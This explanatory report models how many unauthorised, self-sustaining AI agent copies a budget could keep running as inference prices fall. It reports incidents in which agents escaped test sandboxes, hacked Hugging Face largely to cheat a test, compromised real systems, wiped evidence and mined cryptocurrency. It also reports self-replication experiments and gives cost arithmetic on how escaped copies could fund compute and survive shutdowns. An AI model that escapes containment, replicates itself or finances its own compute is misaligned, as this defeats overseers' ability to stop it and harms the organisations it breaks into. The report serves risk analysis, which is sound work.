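# Falling inference prices and the size of a rogue AI population

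## What is a rogue AI population, and what would limit its size?

A rogue AI population is a set of AI agent copies that run without any person's authority and must buy or steal the computing they use. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, browse the web, send messages and spend money. In 2024 METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, identified agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Nobody has yet found such a population sustaining itself, so any estimate of how large one could get has to combine measured quantities, such as the price of computing, with assumptions.

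The size of a rogue AI population is its number of copies. A copy is one running instance of an agent, with its own tasks and computing bill. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that does nothing until someone loads it onto a machine and runs it. Running the model to produce output is called inference, while the process that produced the weights is called training. Running the same file on ten machines gives at least ten copies, since one machine can often serve several at once. Models take in and produce text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of a word, so a 750-word page is about 1,000 tokens. Companies that sell access to models bill by the token. For a copy on rented hardware, the bill is for machine time instead, but more tokens still take more machine time.

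Whether a developer can stop a rogue agent depends largely on who holds the model's weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, so an agent built on one of those models stops when the company cuts off access, unless someone has stolen the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. The Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models, used in the experiments below, are open-weight.

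### What agents have done so far

Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four types. Agents have already broken into systems they had no permission to use and broken out of environments meant to contain them. Full escape and insider infiltration were still hypothetical when Sourbut wrote in October.

The best-documented case dates from July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models on virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet connection. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents bypassed the controls, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to cheat on the test. METR's independent investigation, which the Washington Examiner covered in *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026),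 found that about 700 agents took part in the attack over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised.

There were enough agents to count as a population, but not a self-funding one, because they were running inside OpenAI's tests at OpenAI's expense. Once staff saw what was happening, they began stopping the test runs and quarantined the weights of the main model involved.

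The other incidents of 2026 also appear to have happened during testing. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which its model Claude had compromised the production systems of real organisations, the earliest in April, as Ross McKerchar recounted for the security company Sophos. Fortune (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems before release, had found agents under test creating fake profiles, attacking service providers and wiping the evidence. The latest report is also the least solid. Coleman (2026), in *AI Agents Already Escaped Their Cages*, a personal newsletter, writes that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November for losing control of agents more than 80 times. Even if that is right, the allegation concerns testing, not agents living independently.

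Some specialists dislike the word "rogue". *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (ABC News, 2026) quoted Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, who said the agents had done what their training rewarded, in very poorly secured test environments. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne put the Hugging Face hack down to negligence. Their objection seems largely fair for what happened in July 2026, since the agents were pursuing a task that people had set them. It matters less for estimating the size of a rogue population, because "rogue" here means only that nobody authorised the copies to run, and an unauthorised copy costs the same to run whatever its goal.

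### Could a copy set up another copy?

The older of two relevant sets of experiments is *RepliBench*, published in April 2025 by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the AI Security Institute. They divided self-replication into four areas: getting resources, getting model weights, installing a copy on new computers, and keeping it running there for a long time. They tested five leading models on 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the families, and on the hardest versions of 9. The models struggled to pass the identity checks that financial and cloud companies run on new customers, and to set up installations that lasted. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time.

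RepliBench scored the skills separately. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the safety group Palisade Research, tested the whole sequence in a single run. The agent had to break into a second machine, install a model and the software that turns it into an agent, and start it. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

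| Model | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 47 | 9 | 19% |
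| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 48 | 16 | 33% |

The rise from 6% to 81% that news reports emphasized is too large to be explained by chance, even though the samples are small. But the figure measures something narrower than the headlines suggested. Claude has no access to its own weights, so in these runs it installed a Qwen model instead of itself. The targets were deliberately weak machines with no layered defences, and the prompt named them. Counting refusals as failures lowers Opus 4.6's rate to 72%. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but mostly failed to get a model running there, so nearly all of the gain came from the installation work.

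The open-weight models did copy themselves. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across a chain of four machines on three continents in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. But success became less common further down the chain. For the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

Jeff Watkins, an outside expert at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos needs too much hardware to feasibly replicate this way, and that criminals using agents were the more immediate concern. Agents also seem unlikely to replicate unprompted. Air and colleagues note that the AI Security Institute's measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025,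 but the institute still recorded no spontaneous attempts.

### Carrying capacity

Suppose that a population did get started. Ecologists have a standard way to think about where it would stop. In 1838 the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst published an equation for a population that lives on limited resources, now called the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the number of individuals, t is time, and r is the rate at which the population grows when resources are plentiful. K is the carrying capacity, the largest population the available resources can sustain. The left-hand side is how fast N changes. While N is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. When N reaches half of K, each individual adds to the population at half the original rate, and at K growth stops. Above K the bracket is negative and the population shrinks. K is therefore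 a stable equilibrium, so a population that moves slightly above or below it tends to return.

Projections that ignore the limited supply of machines soon produce impossible numbers. Palisade built a public simulator that combines its measured success rates and copying times and assumes that vulnerable machines never run out. The Decoder, in *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, reported a result for Claude Opus of 13,000 copies in twelve hours, or one doubling every 53 minutes. Another twelve hours at that pace would give about 170 million copies. The larger Qwen model needs two H100s, Nvidia's high-end data-centre processors, so those copies would occupy about 340 million of them. Growth would have stopped long before then because there wouldn't be enough machines. Palisade calls the simulation an upper limit.

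An AI copy resembles an organism in the ways that matter for the equation. It consumes a resource while it runs, can give rise to more copies, and dies when someone shuts it down or its bill goes unpaid. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which TechRadar described in *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, argues that imperfect attempts to control AI reproduction would favour the systems best at escaping, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Such selection requires copies that differ from one another, so it would have little effect on exact duplicates of one file.

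A rogue AI population differs from an animal population in other ways. An animal dies if it goes without food for long enough, but a copy that runs out of money can pause. Its weights can stay on a disk at almost no cost until there is money to run it again, so a population can fall to zero running copies and still recover. Animals also mostly have to feed themselves, while one copy with a good income could pay for dozens that earn nothing. The Hugging Face incident is a weak precedent for this kind of pooling, since OpenAI found that agents on separate tests had combined their discoveries and computing.

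Speed is the other big difference. Air and colleagues measured 30 to 60 minutes per replication, and opening another session on a machine that already runs the model takes less time. A population with money to spend could reach K within days. Its size would then follow K closely, and K changes with prices, the work available and what defenders do.

### Money, work and shutdown

The most obvious limit is money for computing. Air and colleagues put the rent of a single A100, an older Nvidia processor that can run the smaller Qwen models, at $1–2 an hour, or $24–48 a day. The two H100s for the larger model cost $5–8 an hour, or $120–192 a day. The maximum number of copies is the daily budget divided by the daily cost of running one copy. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on the risks of new technology, suggested to ABC News that an escaped agent might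 pay for its own cloud service or run unnoticed on somebody else's bill, and might then spread by hacking more hardware or finding money such as Bitcoin. In a small precedent mentioned by Live Science, an experimental agent broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission in a December 2025 study by scientists linked to Alibaba.

Copies that steal machines are also limited by the number of machines worth stealing. Few servers on the internet have suitable processors, and Air and colleagues think that finding suitable servers that are both reachable and badly defended is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory, though they did not test that step.

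Opportunities to earn are a separate constraint. A copy that lives by freelance work needs clients, and one that lives by fraud needs victims. Both need accounts that survive the kind of identity checks that models struggled with in RepliBench. For example, if a population has money to run 100 copies but paying work for only 60, and copies without work are switched off, the population settles at 60. If the cost of computing then halved, the same money could run 200 copies, but the population would stay at 60 because cheaper tokens would not bring in more clients.

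Defenders would also limit the population by shutting copies down. Cloud providers could close accounts, security teams could clean machines, and police could seize servers. No one knows how fast this would happen, but ordinary intrusions give a rough idea. Air and colleagues cite a median detection time of ten days for companies, and OpenAI's monitoring produced an alert on July 19 about agents that had regained internet access by July 8. If defenders shut down half of all copies within ten days, at a constant rate, they remove about 7% a day. If the population would otherwise grow by 14% a day when small, a figure again chosen purely for illustration, subtracting the removals from Verhulst's equation shows that it would level off at half of K. If defenders removed 14% a day instead, the population would die out, however high K was.

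A population could stay the same size under any of these limits. If money is short, it cannot pay for another copy, but when it loses one, it can spend the freed money on a replacement. If work is scarce, extra copies cannot earn enough to keep running. If defenders are active, the population may add copies only as fast as defenders remove them. Defenders may also decide that a small population does too little damage to justify the expense of removing the last copies, and act only when it grows. This would leave a nuisance population, one that persists at a low, roughly constant and tolerated level.

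Cheaper computing directly loosens only the money limit. It doesn't bring in customers or slow down security teams. It can affect the other limits indirectly, by making low-paid work profitable for a copy or by leaving more income to replace the copies that defenders remove. Below some break-even price, copies would be replaced faster than they were removed. Computing prices are published, but both effects also depend on incomes and removal rates that nobody has observed in a rogue population.

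## How many copies can a given budget keep running?

When money is the tightest limit, a population can keep adding copies until their combined running cost uses up its budget. If the budget is B dollars a day and each copy costs c dollars a day to run, the carrying capacity is

K = B / c

The formula assumes that the copies share their money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on agents that pay their own running costs, instead describes copies that each have their own cryptocurrency wallet and keep what they earn. Some copies would then run out of money while others still had savings, so fewer than B / c would be running.

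### What a working agent uses

An agent works in steps. At each step, its software sends the model the whole history of the task, including the instructions, the files the agent has opened and the results of earlier commands, because the model keeps no memory between steps. The model replies with a short piece of text, usually the next command. Providers store the results of processing the history in a cache and charge much less for text they have already processed.

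The bill therefore has separate prices for fresh input, which the model is reading for the first time, for cached input, and for output, the text the model writes. Some providers also charge extra for putting text into the cache, which is a fourth item in the definitions in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026). Leaving that surcharge aside, the running cost of a copy is

c = h × (F × price of fresh input + R × price of cached input + O × price of output)

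Here h is the number of hours the copy is active each day, and F, R and O are the millions of tokens of fresh input, cached input and output it uses per active hour.

The most useful public figures for these quantities come from *TraceLab*, in which Zhu, Jacob and colleagues logged how 43 developers used two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, between September 2025 and June 2026. The agents worked for 2,783 hours and processed 55.1 billion tokens, which would cost about $40,400 at list prices. That is about 20 million tokens and $14.50 per active hour, or $0.73 per million tokens.

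| Type of token | Share of tokens | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 95.4% | 59.5% |
| Fresh input | 4.2% | 29.2% |
| Output | 0.3% | 11.2% |

Twenty million tokens is about 15 million words, far more new text than any agent reads or writes in an hour. Nearly all of it is the same history, which the model re-reads at each step. At the median step, the model re-read about 119,000 tokens, took in 875 new ones and wrote 214.

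*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower figure from a much larger dataset, 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot's coding agent from the first week of June 2026. On average, the agent worked for 396 seconds after each user message and processed about 587,000 tokens, or 5.3 million tokens per active hour. The TraceLab agents used almost four times as many tokens per hour because each call to the model included a longer history (about 154,000 tokens, against 88,000) and they made calls about twice as often. Both datasets cover programming, and nobody has published comparable figures for an agent that earns money through freelancing or fraud.

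The split between types of token also varies. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) did 2,700 runs of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on five programming tasks. Output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost, partly because many runs used settings that make the model reason at length before acting. The average cost per run rose from $0.12 at the lowest setting to $0.56 at the highest. Cheaper cached input would help a population much less if its copies worked like these runs.

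A low price per token also doesn't guarantee a low cost per task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same 500 programming problems. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. Even with the same model and problem, the most expensive of four runs typically cost twice as much as the cheapest. Runs also tended to cost more on problems the models failed to solve, apparently because the models failed to detect when to stop.

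### How much of the day a copy works

Agents in TraceLab spent 92.3% of the time that sessions were open waiting for a developer to read, think or type. A rogue copy would have no user to wait for, so it could in principle work all day. At TraceLab's pace and prices, that would cost about $348 a day.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* gives a more direct figure. Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, ran 16 agents in a loop that gave each a new task as soon as it finished the last. The experiment cost just under $20,000 over two weeks, or about $89 per agent per day if all of them ran throughout. Carlini counted 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens. These tokens would have cost at most about $16,000 at list prices, so the count probably leaves out most of the cached input.

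A copy that has to wait for clients, victims or slow websites would be active for less of the day, but its bill would not fall in proportion, because providers soon delete unused cached text. Liu and colleagues found that the cache typically still held at least 95% of the history after a pause of less than two minutes, but almost none after more than ten minutes. A copy that resumed after half an hour to answer an email would therefore pay the fresh price for its entire history. On Claude Opus 5.5, at the prices given below, re-reading 119,000 tokens costs about 2 cents from the cache and 48 cents without it.

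### A reference example

If each copy uses 20 million tokens a day, at an average price of $0.50 per million across all types of token, running one copy costs $10 a day. A population with a budget of $10,000 a day can then run 1,000 copies. If the price halves to $0.25, each copy costs $5 a day and the same budget runs 2,000.

All three inputs are illustrative. Twenty million tokens a day is one hour of work at TraceLab's pace and just under four at Copilot's, so these copies are working part-time. The price, though, is close to what a leading model costs. The table below combines TraceLab's mix of tokens with list prices from late October 2026, taken from *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). GPT-6 Luna is OpenAI's cheap small model, and Claude Opus 5.5 is one of Anthropic's strongest.

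| | Illustrative | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input, per million tokens | – | $0.10 | $4.00 |
| Cached input, per million tokens | – | $0.01 | $0.20 |
| Output, per million tokens | – | $0.50 | $20.00 |
| Average price, per million tokens | $0.50 | $0.015 | $0.43 |
| Cost per copy at 20 million tokens a day | $10.00 | $0.31 | $8.57 |
| Copies on $10,000 a day | 1,000 | 32,000 | 1,170 |
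| Copies working 24 hours at TraceLab's pace | 42 | 1,360 | 49 |

If Anthropic still adds the 25% surcharge for cache storage that it applied to earlier Opus models, the Opus figures would be about 9% lower. The Luna figure is less certain because, when tokens cost only 31 cents a day per copy, other costs start to matter. If each copy also needed a small virtual server for the agent's own software, at say $5 a month, the number of copies would fall from 32,000 to about 21,000. The Luna figure also holds only if Luna is good enough at whatever brings in the population's money.

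The price of cached input has a large effect on how many copies a budget can run. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both cost $10 per million tokens of fresh input and $50 per million of output, but cached input costs $0.25 on Fable and $1 on Astra. The reference budget would run 600 copies on Fable and 323 on Astra. Woolf estimates that Anthropic's 75% cut in Fable's cached price made the model 70–75% cheaper to use. That would be right only if cached input were nearly the whole bill. In TraceLab, cached input was nearly all of the tokens but only about 60% of the cost. With that mix, the cut saves 46% and raises K by 86%.

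### Renting machines instead

A population that buys tokens depends on a company that can close its accounts. The alternative is to rent machines and run an open-weight model on them. The bill is then for GPUs, the processors that do the calculations, by the hour. To compare it with a provider's price, divide the hourly rent by the number of tokens, in millions, that the GPU processes in an hour:

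price per million tokens = hourly rent / (tokens per second × 0.0036)

The 0.0036 is 3,600 seconds divided by a million. *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports a chat test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models. Each Nvidia B200 GPU processed 1,599 tokens per second while giving every user 50 tokens of output per second. At that rate, a GPU processes 5.76 million tokens an hour. At a retail rent of $2.60 an hour, a million tokens cost $0.45.

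The result is very different for agents. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* covers a test that replays real coding sessions, in which each B300 GPU processed 71,955 tokens per second at the same speed per user. At $4.25 per GPU-hour, a million tokens cost $0.016. The newer chip explains little of the difference, since SemiAnalysis found B200s and B300s about equally good value for agent work. The difference arises mainly because most tokens in an agent's work are cached, and fetching stored results is much faster than computing them. A price per million tokens from a chat test is therefore a poor guide to the cost of running an agent.

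At $0.016 per million tokens, renting a machine costs about as much as using GPT-6 Luna and roughly a twenty-sixth as much as using Opus 5.5. This assumes the machine is always in use. If it sits idle for half the day, the price per token doubles.

### The minimum viable size

DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up about 800 gigabytes, more than any single GPU in these tests can hold. The operator has to spread the model over several GPUs, in practice a server with eight. At the retail rents above, eight B200s cost about $500 a day and eight B300s cost $816, whether the server runs one copy or hundreds.

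Sharing works because a GPU spends much of its time reading the model's parameters from memory, and one reading can serve many sessions. The memory needed to store every session's history eventually limits the number of sessions. In tests described in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, a B300 server handled 384 agent sessions at once and a B200 server handled 196. If those servers were rented at retail and always full, each session would cost $2.13 a day on the B300s and $2.55 on the B200s.

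A lone copy would have to pay the whole $816. It would get its output faster, but the fastest setting SemiAnalysis lists is 200 tokens per second, only four times the shared speed. Sharing also lowers the cost per token for those who own the hardware instead of renting it, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*. On Nvidia's GB200 system, a million tokens cost $0.120 with about 6 sessions running, $0.067 with 19 and $0.010 with 192.

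This sets a minimum viable size for a population that depends on a large model:

minimum number of copies = daily rent of one server / the most each copy can pay per day

If each copy can pay $10 a day, as in the reference example, it takes 50 copies to cover the rent on a B200 server and 82 to cover it on a B300 server. At $3 a day, it takes 167 and 272. Copies that work around the clock and can each pay less than about $2 a day could not cover the rent on either server, because too few of them would fit on it. This threshold resembles the Allee effect in ecology, in which a species does worse when its numbers are low and may die out below a critical size. A rogue population that fell below its threshold would have other options, such as buying tokens from a provider or switching to a smaller model.

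The minimum budget for running one copy of a small model is very low. Qwen3.6-27B, the model that copied itself across four machines in Palisade's demonstration, would take up about 14 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter. That fits on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. On December 3, 2026, the *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index* listed one such card, the RTX 3090, at $0.17 an hour, so a single copy could run for about $4 a day.

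Above the threshold, K rises with each additional server. The reference budget of $10,000 a day would rent twelve B300 servers and keep 4,608 sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro running continuously. The same budget would keep fewer than 200 copies working nonstop on Opus 5.5, even at Copilot's slower pace.

Rogue copies would probably run less efficiently than the benchmark, because specialists tuned the software for these tests and an ordinary installation can be much slower. A guide to installing DeepSeek V4 Pro from the cloud company Lambda reports 4,561 tokens per second for an entire eight-GPU B200 server, which works out to $1.27 per million tokens at the same retail rent. That is almost three times SemiAnalysis's chat figure, although Lambda's test ran only 32 requests at a time and used longer outputs.

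Hardware makes an even bigger difference. *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (Vaughan, 2026) reports a benchmark of how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Nvidia's GB300 racks served 57.5 agents per GPU, while the older H200 served only 1.4. At that rate, an eight-GPU H200 server would run 11 copies. Part of the gap may arise because Nvidia tuned the GB300 setup itself, while the benchmark's own staff set up the H200 (Artificial Analysis, *First results from AA-AgentPerf*, 2026). Still, a population limited to machines it could rent anonymously or break into would often end up with older hardware.

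A rogue AI population might also pay more than other customers to rent GPUs. In mid-October 2026, H100s cost $2.74 an hour in completed rentals but $3.53 at the median advertised price, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two figures come from different samples, so the gap is only approximate. If a population using false identities had to pay the advertised price, it could run about 22% fewer copies than a customer with the same budget paying $2.74.

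### Steady income and stolen lump sums

K = B / c describes a population with a steady income. As long as the money keeps coming in and prices stay the same, it can keep K copies running indefinitely. (Whether cheaper tokens would also reduce that income is a separate question.)

A population that steals a lump sum has no stable size of this kind. The money buys a fixed number of copy-days, where one copy-day is one copy running for one day. At $10 per copy-day, $300,000 buys 30,000 copy-days, enough for 1,000 copies for 30 days or 100 copies for 300 days. If the price halves, the same sum buys 60,000. The population can then run 2,000 copies for 30 days or 1,000 copies for 60 days, so defenders could face either a larger outbreak or a longer one.

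### How fast K doubles

If prices fall steadily while the budget stays the same, K grows exponentially. Let g be the yearly rate of price decline in log points, meaning the natural logarithm of the price at the start of the year divided by the price at the end. After t years a copy's running cost is c × e^(−gt), so K has grown by a factor of e^(gt). It doubles every

T = ln 2 / g years

A price that halves every year falls by 0.69 log points a year, so K doubles every year. A price that falls by 90% a year falls by 2.30 log points, so K doubles about every 3.6 months. Dividing ln 2 by the percentage (0.9) instead of the log points (2.30) would wrongly give a doubling time of more than nine months.

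The formula holds only if the budget and each copy's token use stay constant. If the budget grows by b log points a year and token use per copy by a, the doubling time becomes ln 2 / (g + b − a). For example, if the budget is fixed and prices halve each year, but token use per copy doubles each year because copies carry longer histories or reason for longer, K does not change.

Falling prices also stretch a lump sum further than the copy-day arithmetic suggests, because each year of running costs less than the one before. A population that paused until prices halved could then buy twice as many copy-days. It could also run indefinitely without pausing. If prices fall at a continuous yearly rate g, keeping N copies running forever costs a finite total of N × (current yearly cost per copy) / g. At $10 per copy per day, with prices halving every year (g ≈ 0.69), $300,000 would support about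 57 copies indefinitely. At constant prices, the money would run out in about 17 months.

Inference prices can't keep halving forever, since hardware and electricity always cost something. If the halving stopped after five years, the money would last about 6.4 years.

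## How fast has the price of a fixed level of capability fallen?

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has recently fallen by about 5 to 13 times a year, according to the two broadest studies of the cheapest models. A tenfold fall means the price ends the year at a tenth of where it started. If a rogue population has a fixed budget and its copies can switch to whichever model is cheapest, these rates would double its carrying capacity every three to five months. Other estimates range from less than 2 to 900 times a year. Researchers have measured different things, and the most extreme figures rest on very few models.

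### Holding capability fixed

Researchers measure how fast AI is getting cheaper by tracking a fixed-capability price, the lowest price of reaching a given benchmark score with any model. Comparing price lists from different years doesn't show this, because the models on them change. Researchers find the cheapest model that reaches the score at each date and fit an exponential trend to the prices. The price falls by a factor of e^g each year, where g is the rate in the doubling-time formula, so each estimate of g gives a doubling time for K.

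Adamczewski (2025), in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, applied the method to six benchmarks for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. One of the six is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. Six models in turn set the lowest price for matching GPT-4's score on it. Three of them were:

| Date | Model | Score | Price per million tokens |
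|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

From the first model to the last, the price fell about 310-fold in 21 months, or 27-fold a year. Epoch AI reports 40-fold a year. Its fitted line is steeper because it starts at $53, above GPT-4's actual price, and ends at $0.08, below Phi 4's. With so few models, the rate depends a good deal on how one fits the line. The capability level is also low. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%.

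Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the score. Its fitted prices reproduce the 900 figure for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, a trend based on four models released over seven months. The actual price fell about 62-fold in those months, which is roughly 900-fold when extended to a full year. Microsoft's Phi 4, a small and unusually cheap model that is good at exams, is the endpoint of 9 of the 21 trends, so it has a large influence on the results. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest drops had all come in the most recent year and might not last.

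### The cost of the whole task

Epoch AI's figures are prices per token, so they don't account for changes in how many tokens a task takes. This matters especially for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) therefore calculated the cost of running an entire benchmark. They took token counts from Epoch AI and the lowest available token prices from archived web pages of the firm Artificial Analysis, covering April 2024 to November 2025.

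They also used more of the data. Instead of picking out one score and discarding most models, they fitted a regression to models with different scores:

ln(cost of benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

The logit of a score is ln(score / (1 − score)). It gives more weight to a gain from 90% to 95% than to one from 50% to 55%, since improvements get harder near the top. β₂ is the yearly change in log cost at a constant score, so the cost of reaching that score falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. The main results leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost.

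| Benchmark | Times cheaper per year | 90% interval | Open-weight models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 | 2.4–11.5 | 4.6 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3–25.9 | 4.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 4.7 | 0.7–32.2 | – |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as prices falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. When they included every model, the factors were smaller, at 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6 a year. The main results better describe the prices for a rogue population that chooses the cheapest model capable of its work. If that population could use only open-weight models, its carrying capacity would double about every five and a half months.

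Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their estimates are lower than Epoch AI's. They count the extra tokens that recent models use, they leave out the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Leaving out the early years can't explain the gap with Epoch AI's highest figures, because the seven-month trend behind the figure of 900 ran from May to December 2024, entirely within the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied. Epoch AI's small number of models per benchmark seems a better explanation.

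Token use can also fall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult math problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The cost fell only about threefold, which implies that the price per token nearly tripled. Someone tracking only token prices would have concluded that this level of capability had become more expensive.

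In the terms used earlier, a token price gives g, while the cost of a whole task already includes a, the growth in token use. Estimates of task cost are therefore better for calculating how many copies a budget can support.

### New abilities get cheaper fastest

How fast the price falls also depends on how advanced the chosen level is. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA Diamond scores, the cost fell by a factor of 31 per year in the highest group and 1.7 in the lowest. K would double in about ten weeks at the highest group's rate and about 16 months at the lowest's.

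*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds a similar pattern with newer data. This second Epoch AI study covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and measures the cost of reaching a given score instead of the price of a token. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by 47% a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year. A summary of the study, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), reports that the cost falls by 66% a quarter (a factor of 75 a year) when a model first reaches a performance level, and by 32% a quarter (a factor of 4.7 a year) two years later.

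The price can fall steeply at first. In one of Roodman and Bye's examples, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for about 0.04 cents. They calculate the drop as 725-fold, or about 80-fold per year.

Companies may be able to charge a premium for a new ability briefly, until competition and better technology bring the price down. The order in which companies release their models may also contribute to falling prices. If a company launches its largest model first and a smaller one a few months later, the cost of a given score can drop sharply without any technical advance.

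A rogue population would need skills that models gained only recently, as Palisade's replication experiments showed. If the price of replication skill follows the same pattern as the price of a given exam score, it is still falling at the fast rate seen for new capability levels. At that rate, a budget that supports 1,000 copies could support about 2,900 after one quarter, compared with about 1,500 at the rate for two-year-old levels.

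### Evidence from coding

Exams are a poor guide to the work of an agent, which has to carry out long, multi-step tasks. Coding benchmarks are closer to that work, but the estimates of the price decline based on them vary widely. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a 4.7-fold fall per year, rests on 13 data points. Its interval extends below 1, so the data are also consistent with a rising price.

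Costs fell much faster on WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model writes code and revises it after feedback. The cost of a given score halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025, which means it fell by a factor of about 64 per year. Different ways of fitting the line give halving times from 1.7 to 2.4 months. On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises which has data for a shorter period, the halving times range from 1.0 to 2.4 months.

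Several differences could account for part of the gap. Almost all the models in the SWE-bench data are closed-weight, so the sample leaves out many of the cheapest options. WeirdML allows only five rounds per task, while an agent fixing real software may take dozens of steps and re-read its history at each one. That history can be billed as cached input, but Gundlach and colleagues had no past prices for cached input and applied current ones throughout, so their SWE-bench estimate doesn't capture any fall in its price.

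That gap is serious because cached input was the largest part of the bill for the agents in TraceLab. A study without past cached prices would leave out the saving from a cut like Anthropic's to Fable's cached-input price.

### Prices across the whole market

The estimates so far mostly follow the cheapest models at each capability level. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) instead estimates how prices have changed across the market, adjusting for improvements in the models. It uses a hedonic price index, which economists also use for computers and other products whose quality changes quickly. (This is Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute, not the Zhu who led the TraceLab study.)

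Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a single capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores. The index comes from a regression of this form:

ln(price) = α + β × capability + month effect

β measures how much more buyers pay for a more capable model. The month effects then trace how prices change for a model of constant capability. Zhu estimated the regression over successive 13-month windows and joined the results, because the premium for capability was itself shrinking.

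From January 2025 to July 2026, the index fell by about 40% a year (0.51 log points), with a wide 95% interval of 10% to 59%. An earlier version of the paper gave 52%, but that estimate included August 2026, when the prices came from a different source.

The average posted price in the data rose by about 7% a year, but the models on sale improved so much that buyers got more capability for their money. The index fell only because of this improvement, since models already on the market barely changed in price.

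At 0.51 log points a year, K would double about every 16 months, compared with three to five months for the cheapest models. The gap is partly due to the index giving every listing equal weight, including models that few people use. For 56 models with usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, Zhu found that quality-adjusted prices fell 1.94 log points in 2025, a factor of about 7. When weighted by token use, they fell 3.07 log points, a factor of about 22. These figures come from one marketplace and one year, but they suggest that prices fell much faster for the models people were buying.

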